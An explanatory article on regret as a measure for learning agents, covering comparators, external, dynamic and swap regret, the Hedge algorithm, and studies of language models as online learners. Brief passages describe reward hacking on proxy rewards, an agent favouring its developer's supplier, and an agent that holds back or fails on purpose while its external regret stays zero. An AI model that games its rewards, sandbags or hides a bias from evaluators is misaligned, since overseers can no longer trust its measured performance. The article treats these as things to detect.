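# Regret for agents whose optimal behaviour is unknown

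## What regret measures, and four ways an optimum can be missing

Regret is the value an agent would have obtained under a stated alternative, minus the value it obtained. Statisticians, game theorists and machine-learning researchers use it to judge agents that make many decisions in a row, especially agents that start without knowing their environment and must learn as they act. Raw scores are hard to interpret alone. A score of 40 is excellent if the maximum achievable was 41 and poor if it was 400. Regret relative to that maximum is 1 in the first case and 360 in the second.

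Regret needs a comparator, which is the behaviour, or set of behaviours, that the agent is compared with. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, most definitions of regret use the best possible behaviour. This works for small, well-understood problems, but for large ones the best possible behaviour is often unknown and sometimes does not exist.

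### A small example

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action at each timestep, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or probabilities of actions, in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with a discount factor that shrinks the later ones. Because chance usually affects the return, researchers compare policies by their expected return, or value, which is the average over all the ways a run could go. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

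Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) give a simple example in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. A service station has room for one customer, who pays a dollar on arrival. The agent can serve slowly for free or quickly for 50 cents per timestep. Fast service always takes one timestep, while slow service has a one-half probability of finishing in each timestep. Because customers talk, the rate at which new ones arrive depends on the longest wait among the last dozen served. The optimal policy is to serve fast every time. A new customer then arrives as soon as the last one leaves, and the station earns a net 50 cents per timestep.

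Suppose an agent that always serves slowly nets 30 cents per timestep. Its regret against the optimal policy is then 20 cents per timestep, or 200 dollars after a thousand timesteps.

### The three parts of a definition

Defining regret requires a scale of value, a comparator, and an assumption about how the world would have responded to the comparator. Papers often state the comparator and leave the other two implicit.

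Regret in the service station example is measured in money, so counting in cents instead of dollars turns a regret of 0.2 into 20 without any change in behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the general case: multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the optimal policies the same but makes every regret ten times larger. This is a more serious problem for preferences than for money, because a person's choices between lotteries determine a scale of value only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) applies this classical result to learned rewards. The constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another, but the multiplier remains, so the size of a regret is meaningful only once somebody has chosen a unit, though its sign is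 meaningful without one.

Dividing regret by the best attainable value removes the unit but makes the result depend on any constant added to the reward. The slow agent loses 20 cents out of 50, or 40 per cent. If the station receives a subsidy of a dollar per timestep, whatever it does, the same behaviour loses 20 cents out of 150, or 13 per cent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes a proportional regret, which divides the agent's loss by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. Changing the unit or adding a constant does not affect this measure, but calculating it requires a second unknown, the value of the worst policy.

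*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, gives the usual comparator as an optimal policy "within a specified policy class". Regret therefore depends on the class, which might contain only "always slow" and "always fast", every rule based on whether a customer is present, or every rule based on the entire history. A larger class sets a harsher standard, and an agent can have zero regret against a class of bad policies.

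The easiest part of a regret calculation to overlook is how the world responds to the agent. Suppose we replay the record of customers who came to the slow agent's station, but with fast service. The same customers arrive and pay the same amount, and the station spends an extra 50 cents each time it serves. By this calculation, the slow agent has *negative* regret, so it was right to stay slow. If customers can respond to shorter waits, its regret is positive, at 20 cents per timestep, even though the agent, the scale and the comparator are the same in both calculations.

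External regret uses the replay to compare the agent with the best single fixed choice. Policy regret also accounts for how the world would have responded to that choice. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced the name because the replay describes an impossible situation in which the world reacts to the agent's actual moves while the agent makes different ones. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) takes an intermediate position, starting from each situation the agent actually reached and letting the world respond from there on.

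### Regret against an optimal policy

Write $V_T(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds, and $\pi^*$ for an optimal policy. The standard definition is then

$$\text{Regret}_T(\pi) = V_T(\pi^*) - V_T(\pi).$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives this form in a footnote. The formula in the main text sums over rounds the reward of the optimal action minus the reward of the agent's action. Taken literally, it evaluates both actions in the states that the agent's choices led to. This is a different assumption about how the world responds, and at the service station it would again favour slow service. The two versions agree when actions don't affect later states. Otherwise, it helps to check which one an author means.

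Theorists mostly care about how this quantity grows. Cumulative regret is the total over $T$ rounds, and per-round regret is that total divided by $T$. If the total grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing the same amount per round, like the slow server with its 20 cents, and has in effect stopped learning short of the target. If the total grows more slowly than $T$ ("sublinearly"), per-round regret falls towards zero. For example, if the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and is 10 after 100 rounds, it will be 100 after 10,000, and per-round regret will have dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. A learner whose per-round regret goes to zero or below is called "no-regret", which is somewhat misleading because its total may still be large and rising.

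Such guarantees exist for small problems. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret as about $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows with the number of states. It therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that works through a web browser, where the number of states is effectively infinite.

### Five questions

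We can test a notion of regret by asking whether it has a definite value in the case at hand, whether anyone can estimate that value from data, whether a learner can drive it to zero per round, whether it ranks agents, and whether an agent can lower it without behaving better. A notion can pass some of these tests and fail others, in combinations that are not obvious in advance.

An algorithm can, for instance, minimise regret without being able to estimate it, as *Chasing Ghosts* (Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz, 2014) shows. The comparators are policies with an internal memory, and the learner sees only the rewards of its own actions, so it loses track of what state each comparator would be in. No algorithm can tell, even roughly, which comparator would have earned the most. *Chasing Ghosts* nevertheless constructs an algorithm whose expected regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T/\log^{1/4}T$.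 This bound is only just sublinear, since going from a million rounds to a trillion lowers the per-round bound by about 16 per cent.

Sometimes no learner can bring its average regret to zero. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to steady reward and the other to a room with no reward and no exit. If it opens the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret is proportional to $pT$ when the left door is the trap and $(1-p)T$ when the right door is, so its regret is linear in at least one case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a trap of this sort to show that the general problem is not learnable, and makes recovery from mistakes a condition for sublinear regret. Sublinear regret can be impossible even without traps. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) considers a problem of choosing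 among options with changing rewards in which every algorithm has linear regret, so it instead requires the algorithm to earn at least a fixed fraction of the best option's reward.

Regret against an optimal policy works well for ranking agents. Two agents in the same environment have the same comparator, so the difference between their regrets is the difference between their returns, and we can tell which did better without knowing the optimum. We do need the optimum to tell how much room for improvement is left, when to stop training, or on which of a thousand tasks an agent has the most to learn. If the comparator depends on the agent's own history, regret no longer ranks agents in this way. Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure does not order agents, since two agents end up in different situations and each agent's regret is measured in its own situation.

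An agent can lower its regret without improving wherever it can influence the comparator's score. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action to which its opponent always responds by making every option equally bad, and then repeats that action. From then on, its losses match those of every comparator, so its regret stops growing.

Averaging causes a milder version of the problem, because a rare situation barely affects mean regret. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulates an agent that learns from experience when humans reward it for carrying out a task. After 20,000 generations, its mean regret, which the simulation counts as lost growth, was about a fifteenth of the lowest that a simpler fixed policy could reach. Yet in one run, the learner carried out the task more often than the fixed policy did in 20 of the 60 situations where humans never reward it. After $J$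 encounters with such a situation, the learner's probability of carrying out the task is $1/(J+2)$, which is still one in ten after eight encounters.

### An optimum nobody can compute

The optimal policy can be unknown in at least four ways. In the mildest case, an optimal policy exists and the only difficulty is finding it.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, train agents on randomly generated mazes. Each maze layout is a level, meaning one fully specified environment from a family. In a few levels, the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door. The training method is meant to pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret has a definite value for every level, but calculating it requires the return of the best policy for that level, and solving each maze optimally to decide whether to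 train on it would defeat the purpose. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) reports the same obstacle in richer game worlds. The problem is worse when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Murphy calls computing the optimal policy in that case "wildly intractable", even with a complete model of the world.

When the optimum is unknown, regret can still be bounded from below. Any known policy is at most as good as the optimum, so the amount by which it outscores the agent is a lower bound on the agent's regret. Finding a policy that does much better than the agent therefore proves that regret is large, but failing to find one doesn't prove that regret is small. For example, if no policy has ever reached a level's exit, the best known score is low and the apparent regret is close to zero, but the level may be either impossible or exactly the one the agent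 most needs.

One way to avoid the problem of a missing optimum is to choose tasks whose optimal behaviour is known. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) does this and measures regret directly. This is a good check on algorithms, but it doesn't help with tasks whose optimal behaviour is unknown.

### An optimum out of the agent's reach

A complete solution may exist, but the agent may be too small or too slow to use it. In a chess example from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move if it had enough time, but its clock would run out first, so it does not play optimally. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the more general claim that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than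 its environment and cannot even represent the best action for every state. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that such an agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution instead of trying to settle on a final one.

Standard regret is well defined here and still ranks agents, but regret per round never goes to zero for any agent that could actually run. Linear growth therefore no longer distinguishes an agent that has stopped learning from one that is doing as well as its hardware allows.

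When an optimum is missing, regret can be measured against a less demanding comparator. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares programs only with other programs for the same machine. Dong and colleagues use a reference class of policies, and their guarantees depend on how long a policy takes to assess. They define a policy's averaging time as the smallest $\tau$ for which its average reward over $T$ steps, from any starting history, lies within $\tau/T$ of its long-run average. For an optimal policy in a complex environment, $\tau$ may be infinite. Their agent competes first with policies that are quick to assess and later with slower ones. Its lasting loss per step depends on how much its simplified representation distorts the environment, however complex the environment is.

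*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) instead measures regret from the best achievable reward minus a tolerance $D$. This changes little as a measurement, because the formula still includes the best reward. It matters more as a target, because a designer who accepts a reward within $D$ of the best can build an agent that stops searching sooner. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) takes a similar approach for worlds that change too fast for any learner to exploit the changes. In all of these approaches, somebody has to decide how much lost reward to excuse, and a generous enough choice will make any agent look good.

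### No optimum at all

Regret can be well defined even when no optimal policy exists. If policy number $n$ earns $1 - 1/n$, each policy is worse than the next, so none is best, but regret can still be measured from the limit of 1. Dong and colleagues define their optimal average reward as a limit of this kind.

A world that never repeats poses a more serious problem. Bowling and Elelimy argue that an environment should count as "continual" only if it has no fixed optimal policy, because learning would end once the agent found one. They add that expected return is impossible to estimate in such an environment, because that would require resetting the world repeatedly. One can always identify the best sequence of actions in hindsight, but it is a poor standard for an agent that could not have predicted it.

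A common fix is dynamic regret, which compares the agent with a different optimal policy at each moment. Murphy explains that guarantees for dynamic regret require a bound on how often and how much the world changes. If the changes never slow down, the bound grows with the number of rounds and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

Preferences alone can also rule out an optimum. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three is best, and no assignment of values to them can reproduce those preferences. Regret then lacks both a comparator and a scale for measuring the shortfall.

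### An uncertain scale of value

In the last case, the agent may easily find an optimal policy, but for the wrong reward. Designers seldom have the true reward function, so they train the agent on a proxy, such as a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) defines regret using a hidden preference score of this type, so its regret is only as meaningful as that score.

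*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. Its regret on the proxy is zero by construction, but it can do worse on the true reward than an agent that acts at random. The paper's example is a coding agent for an electricity grid. A random agent would hardly ever get a change accepted, while an extremely capable one, scored on outage counts and simulated tests, has both the means and the incentive to do something nobody wanted. The theorems hold under stated conditions, chiefly that optimising an arbitrary reward leads to far worse outcomes than uninformed behaviour does, and how well real systems fit those conditions is debatable. Even without those conditions, zero regret on a proxy guarantees nothing about the true reward.

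*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) measures the gap in three small random environments. Adding a bonus to three transitions produced proxies whose optimal policies fell at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters tuned the bonus to put these policies in the bottom quarter, so the results show that a small corruption can be enough to produce a poor policy, but not how often this happens.

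One response is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) computes a policy's regret under each candidate and looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That largest regret bounds the policy's loss if the true reward is among the candidates. The number of candidates depends on what one assumes about people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of the person's irrationality, and that maximising a compatible reward might therefore incur at least half of the worst possible regret.

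The unit of value is also a problem here, because taking the largest regret across candidates means comparing amounts measured under different reward functions. Multiplying one candidate by ten does not change which behaviour is optimal under it, but can be enough to make that candidate determine the result.

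## External regret: comparison with the best fixed choice in hindsight

External regret takes the payoffs as given, so it doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. But an evaluator can compute it without an optimal policy, using only a list of alternatives and a record of the payoff each would have produced.

Suppose an agent chooses among $N$ actions in each of $T$ rounds. Write $r_t(i)$ for the payoff of action $i$ in round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_t(i)$ for the probability with which the agent picks it. The agent's external regret is then

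$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t(i)\,r_t(i).$$

External regret can be calculated from a table of payoffs with one row per round and one column per action. It is the largest column total minus the agent's expected total payoff. The calculation doesn't depend on where the payoffs came from, or on whether some cleverer behaviour outside the table would have earned far more. But the table must include the payoffs of actions the agent didn't take. An investor can look these up because share prices are public, but a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have done on the other drug.

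A learner is no-regret in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every table, including one that an opponent fills in as the game goes on. Murphy contrasts this with the Bayesian approach, in which the agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and maximises its expected return. A Bayesian agent explores the right amount automatically, but only if someone can supply those probabilities. A regret minimiser doesn't need them, but its designer has to work out how it should explore.

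### The Hedge algorithm

Any rule without randomness fails badly against an opponent who knows it. This includes the obvious rule, "follow the leader", which picks whichever action has earned the most so far. With two actions, the opponent can predict the agent's choice in each round, make that action pay 0 and make the other pay 1. The agent earns nothing, while the two actions' payoffs add up to $T$ over $T$ rounds, so always playing the better one would have earned at least $T/2$.

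The exponential-weights algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997 as Hedge, shifts probability between actions gradually instead:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Look up what every action paid in that round, and multiply the weight of each action $i$ by $e^{\eta r_t(i)}$.
4. Go back to step 2.

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is 0.136, Hedge picks an action about 15 times as often as one that is 20 points behind it.

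The proof that this works follows the total weight, which starts at $N$. Let $g_t$ be what Hedge earns on average in round $t$. The total weight grows in that round by a factor of $\sum_i p_t(i)e^{\eta r_t(i)}$, which, by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, is at most $e^{\eta g_t + \eta^2/8}$. If $G$ is Hedge's total over all rounds, the final weight is therefore at most $N e^{\eta G + \eta^2 T/8}$. But it is also at least the weight of the best action alone, which is $e^{\eta G^*}$ if that action earned $G^*$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

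$$R_T = G^* - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because Hedge is then slow to abandon bad actions. The second is large when $\eta$ is large, because Hedge then overreacts to noise. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 rounds and 10 actions, this comes to about 34, or 0.034 per round. With a million actions it rises to only 83, because it depends on the logarithm of $N$.

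No algorithm could do much better. If the choices are ten fair coins that each pay 1 for heads, every strategy earns 500 on average over a thousand rounds, because past tosses don't help to predict the next one. The luckiest coin will typically land heads about 524 times, so every strategy has an expected external regret of about 24. That regret comes entirely from the coin's luck, since every strategy is optimal and has no expected regret against an optimal policy.

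Hedge requires the payoff of every action after each round. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. A variant called EXP3 estimates the full set of payoffs by dividing the observed one by the probability of having taken that action and counting 0 for all the others. These estimates are correct on average but much noisier. EXP3 guarantees regret of at most about $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, or 215 in the same case.

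### Ten rounds with two actions

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and action B does the reverse. Over ten rounds, always choosing A or always choosing B gives a total of 5, so external regret compares the agent's total reward with 5.

| Behaviour | Score | External regret | Regret against the best action in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
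| A coin toss each round | 5 on average | 0 | 5 |
| The paying action every time | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| The other action every time | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that always plays A has zero external regret, although it misses half of the available reward and the pattern is easy to spot. An agent that gets every round wrong has a regret of only 5, because neither fixed action would have earned more than 5.

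The last column of the table gives dynamic regret, which in this setting is

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i r_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t(i)\,r_t(i).$$

It can never be smaller than external regret. Standards between the two, often called switching regret, allow the comparator to change its action a limited number of times. In the example, the comparator can score 6 with one switch (A once, then B for the remaining nine rounds), 7 with three, and 10 with nine. The agent that always plays A therefore has regret of 0, 1, 2 or 5 when the comparator is allowed no switches, one, three or nine, respectively.

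We can get the same effect by adding rules to the list of alternatives. If the list includes "A in odd rounds, B in even rounds", plain external regret against always playing A becomes 5. Hedge works the same way whether its $N$ options are actions or rules, so a designer can make the standard as strict as they like, but the guarantee weakens as the list grows. For ten actions and a thousand rounds, there are about five billion billion sequences with at most five switches, and the formula gives a bound of 147 instead of 34. The algorithm doesn't have to store a weight for each sequence, because moving a small share of each action's weight to the others in every round has nearly the same effect. If the list contains every possible sequence, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and gives no useful guarantee.

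Every learner has this weakness, not only Hedge. If a coin toss decides which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0 in each round, every learner earns $T/2$ on average while the best sequence earns $T$. Guarantees for dynamic regret therefore depend on a limit to how much the world changes. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that limits the sum over rounds of the largest change in any action's average payoff. In the ten-round example that sum is 9, the highest possible, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable.

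*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses dynamic regret to decide which data sources a language model should train on next. The loss on each source changes as the model trains, so the method gives more weight to recent observations. Compared with standard sampling, it improved results on the source where the model performed worst in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

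### Language models as online learners

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in games of this kind, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct and Llama-3-70B-instruct. In each round, the model read the past losses of both actions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and chose the probability of playing each action in the next round. The prompt didn't mention regret or suggest a method. Some of the loss sequences were random, and others followed a straight line or a sine wave.

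In most cases regret appeared to grow sublinearly, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than Hedge. When asked to explain their choices, the models tended to describe adding up or averaging past results and then randomising, which is roughly what Hedge does. Park, Liu and colleagues prove that a model could learn this behaviour from ordinary text if the text pairs noisy evidence about people's preferences with the choices those people made. Whether GPT-4's training data had this structure is unknown. A formula based on the theory predicted GPT-4's choices well on the sequences where GPT-4 did well, and poorly on those where it failed.

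"Appeared to" is necessary because nobody can observe a growth rate in the limit. The experimenters used two tests. One checks whether regret per round fell in more than half of the steps, and the other fits a power of $t$ to total regret and checks whether the exponent is below 1. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o had exponents of 0.85 and 0.86, against 0.60 and 0.64 for Hedge. To keep its input short, GPT-4o received only running totals in these runs. Doubling the number of rounds raises regret by 80 per cent at an exponent of 0.85, and by 52 per cent at 0.60. Both tests are rather lenient. An agent with a regret of 10 at the start and 0.1 per round forever after would pass them because its average regret keeps falling towards 0.1, even though its total regret grows linearly.

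The models also failed in some simple cases. GPT-4 did well on the textbook sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, in which the losses alternate between 10 and 0, because it detected the alternation. Park, Liu and colleagues then made the pattern harder to detect. The two actions still took turns being the bad one, but the bad action's loss was a random number between 9 and 10, while the good action's loss shrank over time. In another sequence, whichever action the model gave the higher probability lost 10 and the other lost nothing. On both sequences, the tests could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Confident choices lead to high regret on the second sequence. One of the two fixed actions must lose 5 or less per round on average, so a model that always puts 90 per cent probability on one action or the other has a regret of at least 4 per round. A model that stays close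 to 50–50 loses only about 5 per round. It has almost no regret if it favours each action about equally often, because both fixed actions then lose about 5 as well.

Later measurements cover newer models, though mostly small ones. *TextBandit* (2025) describes bandit problems purely in words and measures regret against the best arm. Qwen3-4B cut its regret quickly, while Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and the larger Qwen3-8B did badly. All four models had the most regret with five arms but the least with four rather than two, so details of the individual problems probably mattered as much as the number of arms.

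An agent's regret seems to depend a good deal on its memory. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 make yes-or-no predictions after hearing from four experts. When it had only the transcript, its regret was close to that of copying the majority or the expert who had just been right. When it could also write itself a short note after each round, its regret fell considerably. The notes recorded how often each expert had been right, which is the information Hedge stores in its weights.

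The same paper gives an example of how low a standard the best fixed expert can be. Over a thousand simulated prediction rounds, a version of Hedge had an average regret of 4.9, well below its guaranteed maximum of 26. A Bayesian learner had a regret of −27.9 because it could do the opposite of what a bad expert advised, which no fixed choice of expert allows.

Regret has also been used to judge how a model reasons. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures it over the text a model produces while working on a single question, and finds that longer reasoning did not reliably improve the answers of leading models of the time, particularly on hard problems. But the comparator is an optimal policy, which nobody has, so the method has to train on a substitute.

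*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, July 2026) states that off-the-shelf models still struggle with simple problems of this sort. However, the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025, and none of the models above is close to the best available in late 2026, so current models may not share these failures. The clearer change since 2024 is that researchers now use regret to train models as well as to test them.

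### Training on regret

The usual way to teach a model to make decisions is to show it the right ones, which requires somebody to know them. Park, Liu and colleagues avoid this with a training objective they call regret-loss. The trainer generates sequences of losses, lets the model play through them and calculates its regret from the table. Ideally, training would minimise regret on the worst possible sequence, but finding that sequence is too hard. The trainer instead samples $m$ sequences, on which the model has regrets $R_1,\dots,R_m$, and minimises

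$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_j h(R_j)\,f(R_j,k)}{\sum_j f(R_j,k)}\right],$$

where $h$ could be the square and $f(R,k)$ could be $R^k$. This is a weighted average that leans towards the worst cases. If two sequences give regrets of 2 and 10 and $k$ is 3, the second gets 99 per cent of the weight. As $m$ and $k$ increase, the average approaches its value at the worst regret.

Small transformers trained in this way had about as little regret as Hedge on the two sequences on which GPT-4 failed, though GPT-4 still did better in repeated games against other players. Park, Liu and colleagues prove that, for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, the best possible parameters implement a known no-regret algorithm closely related to Hedge. Park and Ozdaglar extend the analysis to models that output probabilities, for which Hedge itself is a stationary point of the objective. Training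 would therefore stay at Hedge if it got there, but the result doesn't prove that it would get there.

Language models produce text, which makes it harder to minimise regret directly. Park, Chen and colleagues have the model play each scenario several times, fine-tune it on the runs with the lowest regret, and repeat. The trainer can calculate regret because they chose the payoffs. The model receives payoff information only after each decision, and it doesn't need the trainer's knowledge of the payoffs to handle new problems after training.

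The best of several runs is partly the luckiest, but a model trained to imitate it can't learn to be lucky, because luck in one scenario doesn't predict luck in the next and the model has only past information. The best it can do is favour the choices that have worked well so far. Park, Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, imitating the perfect choice in hindsight therefore leads to a no-regret algorithm.

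The results are mixed. Gemma-2-9b-it was trained on games of 25 rounds and tested on games of 50, with three actions. On one type of random payoff, training reduced its average regret from 28.5 to 12.1, compared with 38.9 for a standard no-regret algorithm. On another, its average regret barely changed, from 20.6 to 20.5. The worst of 50 runs is more informative, because a no-regret guarantee is about the worst case. For the first type of payoff, the model's worst regret fell from 227 to 122, but the algorithm's was 55. In bandit problems with an unfamiliar type of payoff, regret grew more slowly after training for both Gemma and Qwen3-8B, but the difference in final regret was not statistically significant.

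### Detecting misbehaviour with external regret

External regret is useful for detecting a persistent bias that a single change would correct. Suppose a purchasing agent places a thousand orders with a supplier that saves 0.6 points per order, when one of the other nine would have saved 0.7. Its regret is 100. Hedge, starting with no knowledge of the suppliers, would have had an expected regret of at most 34, so the need to learn doesn't explain the rest. The calculation also identifies the supplier with the highest total savings, and switching to it would correct the bias. The regret figure doesn't show whether the agent was favouring its supplier or was slow to learn.

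External regret does not account for anything missing from the payoff table. If the supplier's goods are stolen but the payoffs record only savings, the agent can buy them and have zero regret. The comparison also leaves out options that nobody listed, such as asking a person before placing the order. It also can't detect an agent that holds back. In the ten-round game, an agent that knows the pattern can play A throughout and have the same regret as one that plays A because it never noticed the pattern.

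A more worrying case is an agent that does well first and badly later. In a twenty-round version of the game, an agent could pick the action that scores in each of the first ten rounds, then deliberately pick the other action in each of the last ten. It scores 10, as does each fixed action, so its external regret is zero. Its early gains over the fixed actions offset its later losses. An evaluator can catch this by calculating regret separately for shorter stretches, because regret over the last ten rounds alone is 5.

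External regret can also fail if the suppliers change their prices in response to the orders, because the table no longer shows what a fixed choice would have earned. The evaluator then needs policy regret. External regret may also miss a bias that appears only on some occasions, since switching to one supplier for every order may lose more than it gains. Detecting such a bias requires swap regret, which measures regret separately for each of the agent's choices.

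## Swap regret: comparison with systematic changes to one's own choices

Swap regret measures how much more an agent could have gained by picking one replacement for each action and using it every time it had chosen that action. Suppose a purchasing agent places 700 orders with supplier A, saving 0.7 points on each, and 300 with supplier B, saving 0.5 on each. Supplier C would have saved 0.7 on each of the 300 orders placed with B. Any other change of supplier would have reduced the saving on an order to 0.3. The agent saves 640 points in all, while the best single supplier, A, would have saved 580, so its external regret is −60, which does not reveal the bias towards B. Replacing B with C and leaving the other orders unchanged would have saved another 60 points, so the agent's swap regret is 60.

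In the notation of the previous section, $p_t(i)$ is the probability of action $i$ in round $t$ and $r_t(i)$ is its payoff. Swap regret is then

$$S_T = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\bigl[r_t(f(i)) - r_t(i)\bigr],$$

where $f$ can be any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Ten actions allow ten billion such rules, but nobody has to check them all, because the best replacement for one action doesn't depend on what replaces the others. An evaluator can take each action in turn, find the best substitute for it over the rounds in which the agent used it, and add up the gains.

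Internal regret is the largest gain from a single replacement, such as choosing C every time the agent chose B. It can't exceed swap regret, and swap regret is at most $N$ times as large, so if a learner's average regret per round goes to zero under one measure, it also does under the other. Many authors, including Hartline (2026) in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treat the two names as synonyms.

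In the ten-round game of the previous section, where A scores in odd rounds and B in even ones, the agent that gets every round wrong has an external regret of 5. Its swap regret is 10, because exchanging A and B would have scored in every round. Its internal regret is 5, because a single replacement corrects half of the rounds.

Hartline's review gives an intuition due to Camara and colleagues. An agent that acts differently on different occasions reveals that it could tell them apart, and its swap regret is low only if it made full use of the information it revealed. An agent that always acts the same way reveals no such information, so it can have low swap regret without using what it knows. In the ten-round game, always playing A gives zero swap regret, whether or not the agent knows the pattern.

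The agent that scores in the first ten rounds of twenty and then fails on purpose in the last ten also has zero swap regret. A scored in half of the rounds where the agent played it, and B would have scored in the other half, so no replacement would improve the agent's total score. As with external regret, the evaluator has to look separately at the last ten rounds, where the agent's swap regret is 10.

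### Sets of deviations

External, internal and swap regret differ only in the changes they consider. Call any rule that alters the agent's choices a deviation, and let $\Phi$ be a set of deviations. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, credit a 2008 paper by Gordon and colleagues with the general definition. If the agent took action $a_t$ in round $t$, its $\Phi$-regret is

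$$R_\Phi = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[r_t(\phi(a_t)) - r_t(a_t)\bigr].$$

If $\Phi$ contains only constant rules, such as "always B", the measure is external regret. Rules that change only one action give internal regret, and the set of all rules gives swap regret. An evaluator who suspects a particular problem can choose a smaller set of rules, such as "wherever the agent bought from a supplier that its developer owns, buy from the cheapest alternative". Adding deviations can raise regret but never lower it. Deviations can also alter whole policies, as in Bowling and Elelimy's measure for agents that never stop learning.

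The definition of swap regret holds the events of each round fixed. It therefore requires the same payoff table as external regret, and it fails in the same way if changing the agent's choices would have changed those events.

### An algorithm with low swap regret

Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a learner with low swap regret out of learners with low external regret. With Hedge as the building block, the construction works as follows:

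1. Run $N$ copies of Hedge, one per action. Copy $i$ has the job of finding the best substitute for action $i$.
2. In each round, let every copy $i$ propose a probability $q_i(j)$ for each action $j$.
3. Find probabilities $p$ that the proposals leave unchanged, so that $p(j) = \sum_i p(i)\,q_i(j)$ for every $j$, and draw the action from $p$.
4. Show each copy $i$ the payoffs of that round multiplied by $p(i)$.

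Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A proposes action A with probability 0.9, and copy B proposes it with probability 0.3. The agent then plays action A with probability 0.75, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$.

The proof depends on step 3, which ensures that drawing an action from $p$ gives the same probabilities as first picking a copy $i$ with probability $p(i)$ and then following its proposal, so the agent's payoff is the sum of what the copies earn. Each copy has low external regret on its own share of the payoffs, meaning no fixed substitute for action $i$ could have earned much more. The agent's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

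Hartline gives a limit of $2\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, with suitably adjusted copies. This is $\sqrt{N}$ times the corresponding limit for Hedge, or about three times for ten actions and a thousand times for a million.

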